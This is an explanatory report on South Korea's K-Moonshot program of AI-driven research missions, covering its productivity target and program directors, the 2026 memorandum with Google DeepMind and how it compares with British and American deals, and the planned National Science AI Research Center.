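# Google DeepMind's role in South Korea's K-Moonshot program and National Science AI Research Center

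## What is K-Moonshot, and why did Korea start it?

K-Moonshot is a South Korean government program that uses artificial intelligence to speed up research on a short list of national problems. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) set out the program on 25 February 2026. It aims to double the country's research productivity by 2030 and complete twelve "missions" by 2035, including faster drug development and a fusion reactor that delivers electricity. On 27 April, the ministry and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that ties the company's research to the program. An MOU states what the parties intend to do together but normally creates no enforceable duties.

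Google DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory, based in London. Koreans have known the name since March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Scientists know the laboratory better for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The company and the ministry share an interest in AI for science, the use of AI to form hypotheses, design experiments, predict results or analyze data. Much of this work uses foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models are the most familiar kind, but foundation models can also learn from protein sequences or satellite readings. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes several steps on its own, such as searching papers, running code and choosing the next step from the results.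 An AI scientist is a system meant to carry out the whole research cycle, from hypothesis through experiment to analysis. For physical experiments, it also needs a self-driving laboratory, where AI chooses the experiments and robots perform them.

### The ministry's diagnosis

The ministry (과학기술정보통신부) gave its reasons in a draft strategy, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026). It argues that science has entered a "fifth paradigm", in which AI contributes at every stage of research, after the data-centered fourth paradigm that the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 2007. It also points to state programs in the United States, the European Union and China, and to the arrival of big technology companies in science. Its examples are Google's weather model GraphCast and biology model AlphaFold 3, and Microsoft's materials model MatterGen. Two months before the MOU, the ministry was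 already citing Google's science models as a reason to move quickly.

By this account, Korea has strong research in biology and semiconductors and is competitive in AI, but its research data are scarce and scattered, and the people who could use them work separately in companies, universities and 23 government-funded research institutes. The institutes include ETRI, which covers electronics and telecommunications, and KISTI, which covers scientific information and supercomputing. The ministry says they have 16,000 specialists and about sixty years of accumulated data.

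Funding rules had deepened the division. For decades the institutes had to win separate projects to cover much of their costs, including salaries, so researchers had little reason to share data with other institutes. The government is now replacing that system with one that organizes the institutes' operations and pay around missions, under a national science plan reported in June (이, 2026, *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*).

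Through K-Moonshot, the ministry wants to pool data, computing and models around a new National Science AI Research Center, and to set missions big enough that institutes, companies and universities have to work on them together. It also thinks the timing is good because no country has yet secured a lasting lead. Digital Today's *Korea's Genesis Mission K-Moonshot takes first step* names the US Genesis Mission of November 2025 as an influence.

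The draft also describes two older models. One is Korea's own G7 project, which ran from 1992 to 2001 and aimed to lift the country into the world's top seven in science and technology. Eight ministries took part, and private companies paid about 56% of the 3.6 trillion won cost. The ministry credits the project with the Korean high-speed train, the first commercial CDMA mobile network and a 256-megabit memory chip. Companies could sell these products and had helped to choose them, because the planning group of seven experts came from industry, universities and institutes.

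The other model is Japan's Moonshot program, which began in 2018 and now has ten goals, from controlling extreme weather to fusion energy. Program directors assemble a portfolio of projects, and project managers under them run the work. In May 2026 the Japan Science and Technology Agency announced 14 project managers for the third goal, on robots that live alongside people (JST, 2026). Korea borrowed the program director role from Japan. In Japan, a government council also decides in the fifth year whether each goal continues or ends. The Korean draft provides for redirecting projects within a mission but has no comparable rule for ending a whole mission.

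### What would it mean to double research productivity?

The ministry measures productivity by Korea's share of the most cited 1% of papers, which was 4.1% in 2023. It wants to raise that share to 8.2% by 2030, which it expects would put Korea in about fifth place. Productivity is normally output divided by input, but this indicator doesn't account for input.

The top 1% citation measure is a fair proxy for influence among scientists, and it allows comparison between countries. A paper reaches the top 1% because other researchers keep citing it, so a laboratory gains little by splitting its results into more papers.

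The share of top papers is a poor proxy for efficiency, because a country can also raise it by spending more. The government's research and development (R&D) budget grew by 19.9% in 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*, and it will grow by another 11.0% in 2027, for a total increase of about a third in two years. If the share of top papers doubled over that period, each won of public money would yield about 1.5 times as much as before, which would be an excellent result but not a doubling of productivity.

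Korea's share also depends on how other countries perform. If AI makes scientists everywhere twice as productive, the share stays at 4.1%, and the ministry misses its target even though Korean research has doubled. The schedule is also tight. The share has to grow by about 10% a year counting from 2023, or about 19% a year if it was still near 4.1% when the program began. Since papers take years to collect citations, the 2030 figure will depend heavily on work already under way. The Genesis Mission allows ten years for a doubling. Korea's own June science plan has a more modest goal for a related measure. 이 reports that it would raise the number of globally influential researchers from 76 to more than 100.

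The draft also doesn't specify the database behind the 4.1% or the rule for counting papers with authors in several countries. Under the simplest rule, such a paper counts in full for each country, so Korean researchers could raise the national share just by writing more papers with well-known foreign laboratories. The indicator would also miss much of what the missions are for, since a reactor for ships or a brain implant may matter a great deal and still produce few highly cited papers.

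The ministry says the usefulness of AI is now proven. In footnotes, it cites two findings to show that AI raises research output. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that AI speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.2 or more in fields such as drugs, materials and semiconductors. The second finding is that researchers who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who do not.

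The footnote gives no authors, but the numbers come from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI, checked its choices against experts' labels, and ran it over 41.3 million natural science papers. They then compared the careers of scientists who had used AI with those of scientists who had not.

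The study compared scientists who used AI with those who didn't, without assigning them to either group. Those who used AI may already have been more productive, or have worked in larger and richer groups or in fields where papers come faster. AI may well explain some of the gap, but the study does not show that giving it to an average Korean laboratory would triple the laboratory's papers, and a national target needs evidence for something closer to that claim.

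The ministry left out the study's less favorable findings. Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics scientists study and 22% less engagement with one another's work. AI research was concentrated in areas where data were already plentiful. These effects are much smaller than the career advantages, but they are directly relevant to K-Moonshot's indicator. Citations are also easiest to get in crowded, data-rich subjects, so Korea's share of top papers could rise while its scientists explored less.

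### The twelve missions

The February document listed twelve candidates. Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* reported that a meeting of science and technology ministers finalized the list on 11 March, keeping all twelve. The ministry had also asked the public for ideas between December and January and received 1,786 proposals. It scheduled its review of the main proposals for late February and early March, when the twelve candidates had already been listed, so it is hard to see what difference the proposals made.

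The dates below come from the draft. After the March decision, the ministry left each mission's roadmap for the program directors to complete, so the targets are a starting point.

| Field | Mission | Target for about 2030 | Target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Drug development ten times faster | AI methods to propose, design and optimize drugs | Ten AI-driven blockbuster drugs |
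| Biotechnology | Commercial brain implants | Treatments for spinal cord injury, speech loss and Parkinson's disease | Help for blindness, dementia and depression |
| Energy | Ships with small modular reactors | Basic design and tests of main equipment (2029) | Full design, construction under way |
| Energy | Small Korean fusion reactor | Finished design | Demonstration of power generation |
| Energy | Affordable high-efficiency solar modules | 30% efficiency on 200 cm² | 35% efficiency on 800 cm², with storage and building microgrids |
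| Physical AI | Humanoid robots | Korean robots for housework and care | Humanoids that live alongside people |
| Physical AI | General-purpose models and computing for robots | Core technology | Use across industry and daily life |
| Space | Data centers in orbit | Core technology tested in space | Launch and trial service |
| Materials | Security of supply in rare earths | Full replacement of heavy rare earths | Drastic cut in light rare earths (2033) |
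| AI scientist | World-class AI scientist | AI that works with researchers on hypotheses and experiments | Fully autonomous discovery |
| Semiconductors | Fast, low-power AI accelerators | Core technology for tiny and stacked chips | New chips for very large AI models and for devices |
| Quantum | Error-corrected quantum computer | Fully Korean-made quantum computer | 1,000 industrial problems solved with quantum computing and AI |

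It will be easier to check whether a solar cell reaches 35% efficiency on 800 square centimeters than whether humanoids "live alongside people". AI's role also varies a lot between missions. The AI scientist mission is entirely about AI, while in the design of a ship's reactor AI is a supporting tool, and the plan calls for an AI-based simulator to shorten development and testing.

Weather and climate, one of the areas of joint work under the MOU with DeepMind, is not among the twelve. The strategy instead includes it as one of six fields in which the ministry wants a scientific foundation model. That model would cover the whole Earth system.

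### Who is in charge?

Each mission has a program director. The ministry's draft promised directors strong powers to plan a mission's projects from early technology to commercial use, reset a project's aims, and decide after milestone reviews whether a project moves to its next stage. A task force led by Bae Kyung-hoon, who is both deputy prime minister and science minister, oversees the directors. Progress reports go to the regular ministers' meeting, and the ministry promised to publish the main results.

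Asia Business Daily reported that by March, 161 companies had said they were willing to cooperate with K-Moonshot. The ministry planned to bring 88 of them, specialists in AI models, computing and data, into a standing partnership and to offer partners research data and computing time in return.

The draft gives no total funding figure for K-Moonshot. The ministry planned to reserve part of the institutes' existing funds for strategic research, link relevant programs at other ministries, and seek money for new large projects in the 2027 budget. A director therefore has to direct the use of money that mostly belongs to other organizations. To address this, the ministry proposed a special law in February that would give the new way of managing research a legal basis.

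Bae appointed twelve directors on 27 May, about two months behind the draft's timetable. At a ministry seminar in April, panelists from universities, industry and institutes had called for long-term investment and a research culture that tolerates failure, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Solving Scientific Challenges with AI"... Government Launches Full-Scale 'K-Moonshot' Project*.

In June the criticism turned to the directors' powers. Digital Today's *K-Moonshot project stumbles at start* cites unnamed critics, some of whom wanted tighter controls on directors, who would influence how resources were allocated. Others doubted that directors would have much influence on budget decisions, since they had no power of approval. The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), a state think tank, took the second view. It argued in a policy brief that directors need budget authority and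 the power to change projects, according to Park (2026) in *Budget Authority for Program Directors Crucial for 'K-Moonshot' Success*. Koo (2026), in *STEPI outlines execution strategy for K-Moonshot project's success*, adds that the institute wanted a special law to guarantee directors autonomy and priority in the budget.

By 18 June the program had lost a director. Within a month of his appointment, Lee Min-hyeong, the 24-year-old head of a start-up, offered to give up the AI scientist mission. The ministry cited personal reasons. Asia Business Daily's *K-Moonshot Faces First Major Test* reports that Lee first heard he could keep his company, sought his investors' approval on that basis, and then had to choose between the company and the mission. The directors had started as part-time advisers, but the ministry was about to make them specially appointed researchers under the National Research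 Council of Science and Technology, which oversees the institutes. That status rules out a second job.

People in the science community told the newspaper that the problem went beyond one appointment to the design itself, because the ministry had given outside experts authority before it had proper vetting and conflict-of-interest rules. Recruitment is difficult in any case, since company heads have conflicts of interest, professors often lack experience bringing products to market, and leading scientists abroad are hard to attract.

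The ministry answered most of these points. It insisted that directors have broad authority over roadmaps and the make-up of projects, and it was considering letting them speak at the ministers' meeting. It promised annual and milestone evaluations. It also ruled out part-time directors and said it would bar directors from reviewing projects in which they have an interest. These rules address the conflict-of-interest complaint, but they exclude anyone who won't leave a company. The ministry first planned to fill the vacant post with the head of the new Center. On 7 August it opened a public competition instead, with an appointment planned for September, according to Asia Business Daily's *Science Ministry Invites Applications for K-Moonshot AI Scientist Mission PD*.

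The rules took effect on 30 June. 이데일리's *과기정통부, K-문샷 PD에 기획·조정 권한 준다* (2026) describes a ministry directive that defines the directors' powers and responsibilities, mainly for planning and coordination. A directive is quick to issue because it needs no vote in parliament, but for the same reason it binds little beyond the ministry's own administration. It can't give a director first claim on another ministry's budget, which is why STEPI wanted a law.

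### The roadmap, the SEED projects and the 2027 budget

*과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”* (송, 2026) reports that the ministers' meeting adopted a strategic roadmap for K-Moonshot in September, and that the ministry held a seminar on 10 November to examine whether the conditions for carrying it out were in place. More than eight months after the ministry had identified scattered research data as a problem, officials were still promising to standardize the data and open it up. They also promised to build computing infrastructure and to see that the program produces industrial and economic results as well as science.

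At least one mission had become more concrete by then. On 14 October the semiconductor mission's steering and technical committees began work, with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, Korea's two big memory makers, among the participants. They aim to improve computing performance and power consumption a hundredfold by developing devices, memory and packaging together (송, 2026, *K-문샷 반도체 미션 가동…정부-삼성-SK 뭉쳐 반도체 성능 100배 개선 도전*). The February draft did not include this figure.

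On 12 August the science and industry ministries presented a second list of grand projects, called the "Seven Major SEED", at a meeting with President Lee Jae-myung. The projects cover small modular reactors, fusion, next-generation renewable energy, quantum technology, space and aviation, advanced biotechnology, and supply chains for critical minerals and materials, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea unveils future technology projects, targets moon landing by 2030* (2026). Most of these fields also appear in the K-Moonshot table.

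SEED and K-Moonshot differ partly in purpose. SEED is an industrial plan to find new sources of growth beyond semiconductors and AI, whereas K-Moonshot is meant to change how research is done by using AI. Their targets do not always match where they overlap. The K-Moonshot draft aims for commercial treatments for brain disease by 2030, while SEED, as described in The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 7 tech projects for securing future growth engines* (2026), aims for a commercial brain-computer interface product by 2035. In quantum computing, SEED aims for a machine with 100 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) by 2029, while the K-Moonshot draft assigns one institute to build a 1,000-qubit-class machine. Both plans aim for a Korean fusion reactor by 2035.

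The budget proposal of 1 September included 3.7 trillion won (about $2.6 billion) in R&D funding for SEED in 2027. *정부, 7대 SEED 프로젝트 계획 확정…내년 4조 투자* (송, 2026) reported that on 30 September the government put that year's public investment in SEED at 4 trillion won. The 1 September proposal also included 5.8 trillion won for three "mega-projects" in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centers.

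SEED and the mega-projects, but not K-Moonshot, are also among the four pillars of the government's investment strategy for 2026 to 2030, with projected public R&D spending of more than 200 trillion won. The other two pillars are a stronger research ecosystem and more efficient spending, according to *'추격형 성장' 꼬리표 뗀다…대체불가 기술강국 승부수* (송, 2026).

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 39.4 trillion won (about $28 billion) for R&D. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) lists money for AI, regional research, basic research and young scientists, and puts SEED and the mega-projects first among the priorities. It gives no separate figure for K-Moonshot. That fits the February plan to draw on other programs' funds, but it makes the program's size very hard to judge. The plan also leaves some missions better placed for funding than others. Fusion, solar cells, quantum computers,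 brain implants and rare earths can all draw on SEED, and the mega-projects cover chips and robots. The AI scientist, the mission closest to DeepMind's research, has no obvious counterpart in either, and the uses named for the 4 trillion won of AI money are physical AI, data centers and AI in industries such as manufacturing.

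## What did Google DeepMind and the science ministry agree to do?

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, signed the MOU with Bae Kyung-hoon on 27 April 2026 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol. It was his first visit to Korea in ten years, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026).

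Earlier that day, Hassabis had met President Lee Jae-myung and given him a Go board signed by himself and Lee Sedol. Yi (2026) reports in *Google to open AI campus in Korea* that the president called existing international rules for safe AI insufficient. Hassabis agreed, but thought that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, made such rules hard to establish. He wanted Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore to start building a broader framework. The president also raised the idea of a base wage for people who lose their jobs to AI, according to the news site GDN Online.

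This meeting produced the most concrete offers of the day. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, told reporters that Google would open an "AI Campus" in Seoul and that Hassabis had responded well to a request for at least ten Google researchers.

After the signing, the two sides held a roundtable with Korean experts. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"* lists two professors who work on biology and new drugs, Chaok Seok of Seoul National University and Wooyeon Kim of the technical university KAIST. The other two were the director of the new National Science AI Research Center and the chief technology officer of AIM Intelligence, an AI safety company. The list includes no weather or climate scientist, although the agreed fields include weather and climate.

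### The terms, item by item

Neither side appears to have published the text of the MOU. The public details come from the ministry's announcement, which Korean newspapers reported in detail, and from Google DeepMind's blog post *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026). Neither specifies a sum of money, a number of projects or a product, such as a shared dataset or a jointly built model. The ministry set how often meetings would take place, and Korean officials gave a year for the campus, but DeepMind gave no deadline for anything it would do itself.

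The table sorts the items by how firmly the two sides worded them. "Firm" describes a public statement that something will happen, whether or not Korea could enforce it.

| Item | The ministry's account | DeepMind's post | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Campus in Seoul | Google will establish it | Google will establish it | Firm promise |
| Joint working group | Online meetings every quarter, one meeting in person each year | No mention | Firm promise, but only in the ministry's account |
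| Access to science models | No models named | Access through the campus, with five systems as examples | Promise without terms or dates |
| Work with universities and the ministry's AI bio hubs | Support for the hubs | "Exploring collaborations" | Intention to explore |
| Internships at DeepMind | Both sides will identify opportunities | Exploring opportunities for Korean students | Intention to explore |
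| AI scientist | A field of joint work | Joint exploration and technical advice | Intention to explore |
| Global AI hub in Korea | Further discussion | No mention | Intention to explore |
| Life sciences, weather and climate | Joint research and researcher exchange | Faster discoveries with DeepMind's models | General aim |
| Scientific data, building and testing AI models | Cooperation | No mention | General aim |
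| Responsible use of AI | Joint research on safety frameworks and safeguards | Research and best practices with the Korean AI Safety Institute | General aim |

The promise to collaborate with the institute on research and best practices is in the last row because almost any contact would satisfy it. The row could go higher, because DeepMind wrote that it "will collaborate."

The ministry and DeepMind describe the same fields of work but differ on where it will happen. The ministry wants joint research and researcher exchange to center on the National Science AI Research Center. DeepMind describes its own campus as the hub where Korean scientists will work with Google's experts and get access to its models. Its post mentions the Center only near the end, as an example of infrastructure the government is investing in. Both plans could go ahead, but Korean scientists visiting a company's office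 to use its models is a different kind of partnership from the company's researchers working in a national institute.

The accounts also differ on what each side would contribute. The ministry included the use of scientific data and the joint development and validation of AI models, areas where Korea's public institutes could contribute a lot. DeepMind's post is almost entirely about Korean researchers using systems DeepMind has already built. It names AlphaFold, AlphaGenome for the effects of DNA mutations, AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms, WeatherNext for forecasts, and AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents that proposes research hypotheses. It also includes energy, a field missing from the ministry's list.

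It is hard to see what the agreement changes for AlphaFold. DeepMind reports that more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold. Beyond that, it offers only to "explore accelerating" predictions for proteins, DNA and RNA.

Some differences between press reports are probably due only to translation. One Asia Business Daily article, produced with the help of AI translation, says the partners "seek to establish" practical cooperation, while the same outlet's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'* says they will "explore" it. DigitalToday describes the two sides as providing internships, but KPL's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026), which carries a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes them as only identifying opportunities. The weaker reading is safer for the internships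 because DeepMind's own English text uses the word "exploring".

Neither party's announcement assigns a DeepMind researcher to a K-Moonshot mission. Financial News went further than both, reporting that DeepMind's researchers would take part directly in large R&D projects to solve national problems in biotechnology, climate and energy. The ministry may hope for this.

It would have been difficult to assign anyone in April, because the ministry appointed its program directors a month after the signing. It therefore chose the fields of cooperation before anyone was in charge of a mission and could say what that mission needed. The working group had to turn these broad fields into projects while the Korean side was still filling its own posts, including the AI scientist post, which fell vacant again in June.

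### The AI Campus

DeepMind described the AI Campus as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices". The next day, the ministry said Google would completely remodel its existing campus for start-ups in Seoul's Gangnam district, with a site of about 2,000 square meters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*. The two descriptions are consistent if Google counts the start-up campus among its offices.

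At ordinary office densities, 2,000 square meters would hold perhaps 150 people, or fewer if part of the space is for events. That is enough for a meeting place and several research teams. Neither side mentioned laboratories, so experiments to test predicted drugs or proteins will presumably take place at the Korean partners' own sites.

DeepMind plans to begin by exploring work with Seoul National University, KAIST and the ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs. Korean accounts of the plan also include start-ups, but DeepMind mentioned only academia and research institutions when it described the campus. It named none of the 23 government-funded research institutes, though its list of first partners is open-ended and they may well join later. K-Moonshot is supposed to bring those institutes together, and a partnership that begins with two universities and three hubs leaves most of that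 work to the ministry.

It is unclear whether the campus is part of the MOU. Reuters' *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (2026) reported, citing Kim, that the ministry and the company signed an MOU "on the campus". Most Korean reports describe an agreement about research, talent and responsible AI, with the campus as a supporting measure. The distinction would matter if Google changed its plans, although the public promise probably puts more pressure on the company than the MOU does.

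Kim's account of the ten researchers was also less definite than some headlines suggested. Yi quotes him as saying both that Hassabis agreed to "actively consider" sending researchers and that Hassabis "instantly accepted" the request for at least ten. In GDN Online's report, also based on Kim's remarks, Hassabis said he would consider it. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* repeats both versions without resolving the difference.

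The reports also differ on who would come. Some describe engineers from Google's US headquarters, while Asia Business Daily describes DeepMind employees. The difference matters because a general software engineer and a specialist in protein models would be useful for very different things. DeepMind's post does not mention the request, so it is best to say only that Hassabis agreed to consider sending the ten researchers.

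Korean officials and newspapers emphasized that the campus was a first. Kim called it the first of its kind in the world for Google, and Financial News called it DeepMind's first AI campus outside the United Kingdom. Neither claim appears in DeepMind's own post. Seven weeks earlier, Google had opened a similar place in Berlin, which *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) describes as a hub where researchers from DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud meet people from science, business and politics. Seoul may still be the first site that Google calls an AI Campus, or the first with a link to a national research program.

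The strongest promise in the agreement was that Google would open the campus within 2026. Quartz (2026) also reported that it would be running before the end of the year. There seems to have been no public announcement of an opening by early December. With less than a month left, Google could still meet the deadline, and a remodeled office can start work without a ceremony.

### The working group and internships since April

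The other terms are vague, and the ministry is relying on the joint working group to settle detailed projects and plans for carrying them out. The group is supposed to meet by video each quarter and in person once a year. On that schedule, it should have met online at least twice by December. It is unclear whether it did, or whether it has approved any projects. The two sides did not promise in April to publish minutes or a list of projects, so the group could be making progress that outsiders can't see.

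Hassabis said he hoped to help train the next generation through internships "at our AI hub" and other programs, according to GDN Online. This could mean placements at the Seoul campus, but the ministry wrote of Koreans experiencing DeepMind's research environment firsthand, which sounds more like joining one of its existing teams. The April accounts don't specify how many interns there would be, when they would start, who would choose them or who would pay them, and no first group is publicly known. In its post, DeepMind also mentioned 50,000 scholarships for Google's AI Essentials course, but Google had already provided these to job seekers, and they have little to do with training researchers.

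On 20 May, less than a month after the MOU, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that the government was discussing whether to adopt DeepMind's AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve. These talks were more specific than anything in the April announcements because they concerned named products. Adoption would still require decisions about users, data and payment.

김 (2026) reports in *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여* that Hassabis then stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the research organization. Google also broke up the team behind the Nobel-winning chemistry work and moved its members to developing Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose AI models. John Jumper, a central figure in the AlphaFold research, had already left.

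The MOU did not depend on Hassabis keeping his job, and the change in leadership was smaller than it looked because, as 김 notes, Kavukcuoglu had already been running research operations. The breakup of the chemistry team could matter more to Korea. Researchers can keep using AlphaFold without its creators, but joint research in the life sciences needs people at DeepMind with the time and knowledge to do it. Hassabis's oral reply about the ten researchers is also weaker now that someone else manages the staff. The move toward Gemini may, however, help the parts of the partnership that use AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve, since both run on Gemini.

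### How do the British and American agreements compare?

DeepMind describes the Korean agreement as part of its National Partnerships for AI, an initiative for working with governments. Singapore's digital ministry signed a similar MOU with Google, DeepMind's parent, on 20 May for what it called a National AI Partnership, according to MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). Despite the similar name, it isn't clear that this agreement is part of DeepMind's initiative.

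Two slightly older agreements are closer to the Korean one because they also offer DeepMind's science tools to a country's researchers. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) describes the British partnership of December 2025. Two DeepMind executives, Kohli and Lue, describe the American agreement in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*. The Department of Energy reached agreements with 24 organizations, including DeepMind, for the Genesis Mission.

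| Question | South Korea | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which access? | DeepMind's "most advanced" science models, with five systems as examples | Priority access to AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext | Accelerated access to the same four systems |
| For whom? | Academia and research institutions, starting with talks at two universities and three bio hubs | British scientists | Scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories |
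| With what dates? | Campus in 2026, according to Korean officials; none for the models | Automated laboratory in 2026; none for the models | AI co-scientist at once, the other three in early 2026 |
| What has DeepMind delivered? | No announced opening of the campus by early December 2026 | Unclear after the launch | AI co-scientist from the first day, by DeepMind's account; the rest unclear |

The tools are nearly the same in all three countries, and DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve in almost the same words in its American and Korean posts. The American offer was more definite than the Korean one, however. When the American offer was announced, laboratory scientists could already use AI co-scientist through Google Cloud, and three more systems were to follow within months. Korean scientists were to get access through a campus that did not yet exist, after talks with institutions that might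 not include their own.

The Korean announcement also lacks the words "priority" and "accelerated". This may matter little for systems that are already open to researchers everywhere, but it could affect who gets access first to newer or restricted systems, and to computing time when demand is high.

The American terms were stronger for ordinary reasons. The Department of Energy could arrange access for 17 laboratories in one agreement, and Google already had a version of Gemini for government users. DeepMind also had older ties to American public science. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that the department's Brookhaven laboratory helped found, and the US National Hurricane Center was already using DeepMind's forecasts. DeepMind did not offer an access program to Korea's group of 23 institutes, the country's closest equivalent to the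 national laboratories.

The British agreement includes a laboratory, which is a more expensive commitment than access. DeepMind said it would open its first automated laboratory in the United Kingdom in 2026. The choice of country is unsurprising, since DeepMind is based in London. According to Kahn, robots there would make and examine hundreds of materials a day under Gemini's direction, partly to find new superconductors. Korea also wants self-driving laboratories, but DeepMind did not offer it one.

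The Korean agreement also differs in its fields of research. DeepMind agreed to work on fusion energy and new materials in Britain, and planned to explore both with the national laboratories in the United States. Neither field appears in the accounts of the Korean agreement, although K-Moonshot has a mission to build a fusion reactor and others that depend on better materials, such as the solar cell mission. The joint fields in Korea do include weather and climate, which has no K-Moonshot mission of its own. If the working group wants to bring the partnership closer to K-Moonshot, fusion would be an obvious subject to raise, since DeepMind has already offered to work on it elsewhere.

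Few financial details of the three agreements are public. DeepMind's William Isaac told Kahn that the safety research, which is only one part of the British partnership, involved no financial exchange and that both sides would contribute people and resources. Google had separately committed earlier in 2025 to invest £5 billion in the United Kingdom. Kohli and Lue do not give a price for the American laboratories' access or say how long it will last.

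Neither launch account can show whether DeepMind met its later dates for the British laboratory or the three other American tools. The American agreement is still the easiest to check because it specifies the systems, their users and when they would be delivered. The Korean working group could make its own agreement equally clear, without renegotiating the MOU, by publishing a list of which institutions will receive which systems and when.

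## What is the National Science AI Research Center for?

The National Science AI Research Center (국가과학AI연구센터) is meant to provide Korean scientists with research data, computing power and AI models. The ministry also wants it to be the hub for joint research and researcher exchanges with DeepMind, which calls it the National AI for Science Center (NAIS) in English. Yoo Yong-gyun heads the Center, which belongs to the National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST), the body that oversees the 23 government-funded research institutes.

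The Center's opening date is unclear. In April the ministry expected it to begin operations in May, according to Asia Business Daily, and Google DeepMind gave the same month. Yoo was already appearing in public as its director. But on 29 July, 박 (2026), in *유용균 단장 "2035년되면 과학자가 곧 하나의 연구소"*, reported that the Center was still a project group within NST and would become a formal center on 1 August, with Yoo staying on. In September NST's chair, Kim Young-sik, said it had launched this year, in an interview with 정 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 김영식 NST 이사장 "AI시대, 출연연 경쟁력 키워야"*. A team was probably at work by the spring or early summer and gained formal status later, but there seems to be no public confirmation of a May opening.

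None of these accounts gives the Center's budget, staff size or address. The published sums are for programs around it, and they are small. Kim said NST was supporting 15 projects in 2026 that combine AI with other fields, at 200 million won (about $140,000) each. That might pay two or three researchers for a year. The best projects will move to practical trials in 2027. 정 reported that the ministry also started a program of six larger projects in June, in fields such as biology, materials, batteries and earth science, with a total of 22.5 billion won until 2029. An official said she expected their models and data to help get K-Moonshot going.

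Several other Korean bodies have similar names. The National AI Research Lab, also called the National AI Research Hub, opened in Seoul in October 2024 as a base for international AI research, with 94.6 billion won planned by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Korea opens nat'l AI research lab to boost AI competitiveness* (2024). It has its own director, 김기응, and held an open day in Seoul's Seocho district this October. The National AI Computing Center is a data center project. The ministry is also setting up university centers for AI in science, 20 at first and 40 by 2028, which will train students and do basic research.

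### The shared platform

In the ministry's February draft, the Center's two functions are to run a shared online platform and to give AI specialists and other scientists a place to work together.

The platform would offer researchers four basic services:

- **Data:** a catalog of Korean and foreign datasets, a database of results from published papers, and help with turning raw records into "AI-ready" data that a model can learn from.
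- **Computing:** time on the institutes' own processors and on commercial cloud services.
- **Models:** hosting for AI models, and benchmark tests of how well they work.
- **Expert help:** specialists who run a first trial, choose a model design, set up the processors and tune the result.

The ministry also wants to build its autonomous AI scientist on the platform, connected to self-driving laboratories.

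Yoo describes a "science AI operating system", which is probably the same platform, or the part of it that researchers will see. 박 reports that Yoo planned to run part of a prototype in 2026 and begin full service in 2027.

In the following example, the services come from the ministry's draft, but the researcher and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a scientist at the Korea Institute of Materials Science wants to make a strong permanent magnet without heavy rare earths, one of K-Moonshot's targets for 2030. She starts with the catalog and finds 4,000 measurements from her own institute, another institute's simulations of 60,000 crystals, and a table of values from published papers. The three sets use different units, and many of the older measurements don't record the temperature. Software converts the units and flags the gaps, and a specialist decides which records are still usable.

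The Center's AI specialists then run a short trial. They take a general materials model, train it further on her data, and test it on 500 magnets left out of the training data. If its predictions are no better than those of a simple formula, she has lost a few days. If they are much better, the Center gives her 32 processors for a week, and the model ranks two million possible compositions. She makes the best 20 in her laboratory. Most will probably disappoint, but she sends all 20 results back to the platform so that the next model can be trained on them.

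The failures matter because journals publish relatively few of them. A model that learns only from papers is trained on many materials that worked and few that didn't, and it needs both to tell them apart. The institutes' unpublished records could therefore be the most valuable thing on the platform, and DeepMind can't get them from the scientific literature.

In practice the scientist might never reach the trial, because the other institute first has to share its simulations.

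### Collecting the data

The ministry plans to start with the 23 institutes, the science and technology universities such as KAIST, and other research bodies under its control. It wants to collect the easier data first: theoretical calculations, sensor readings and the output of self-driving laboratories. Machines produce these records in a fairly consistent form, and other scientists can check them. Software would collect the data automatically at large facilities such as particle accelerators. Specialist centers for fields such as materials and biology would set common standards and develop tools that label data, clean them and remove personal details.

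This order is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part for later. Much of the institutes' sixty years of data must predate any common format, and some probably makes sense only to the people who collected it, many of whom will have retired.

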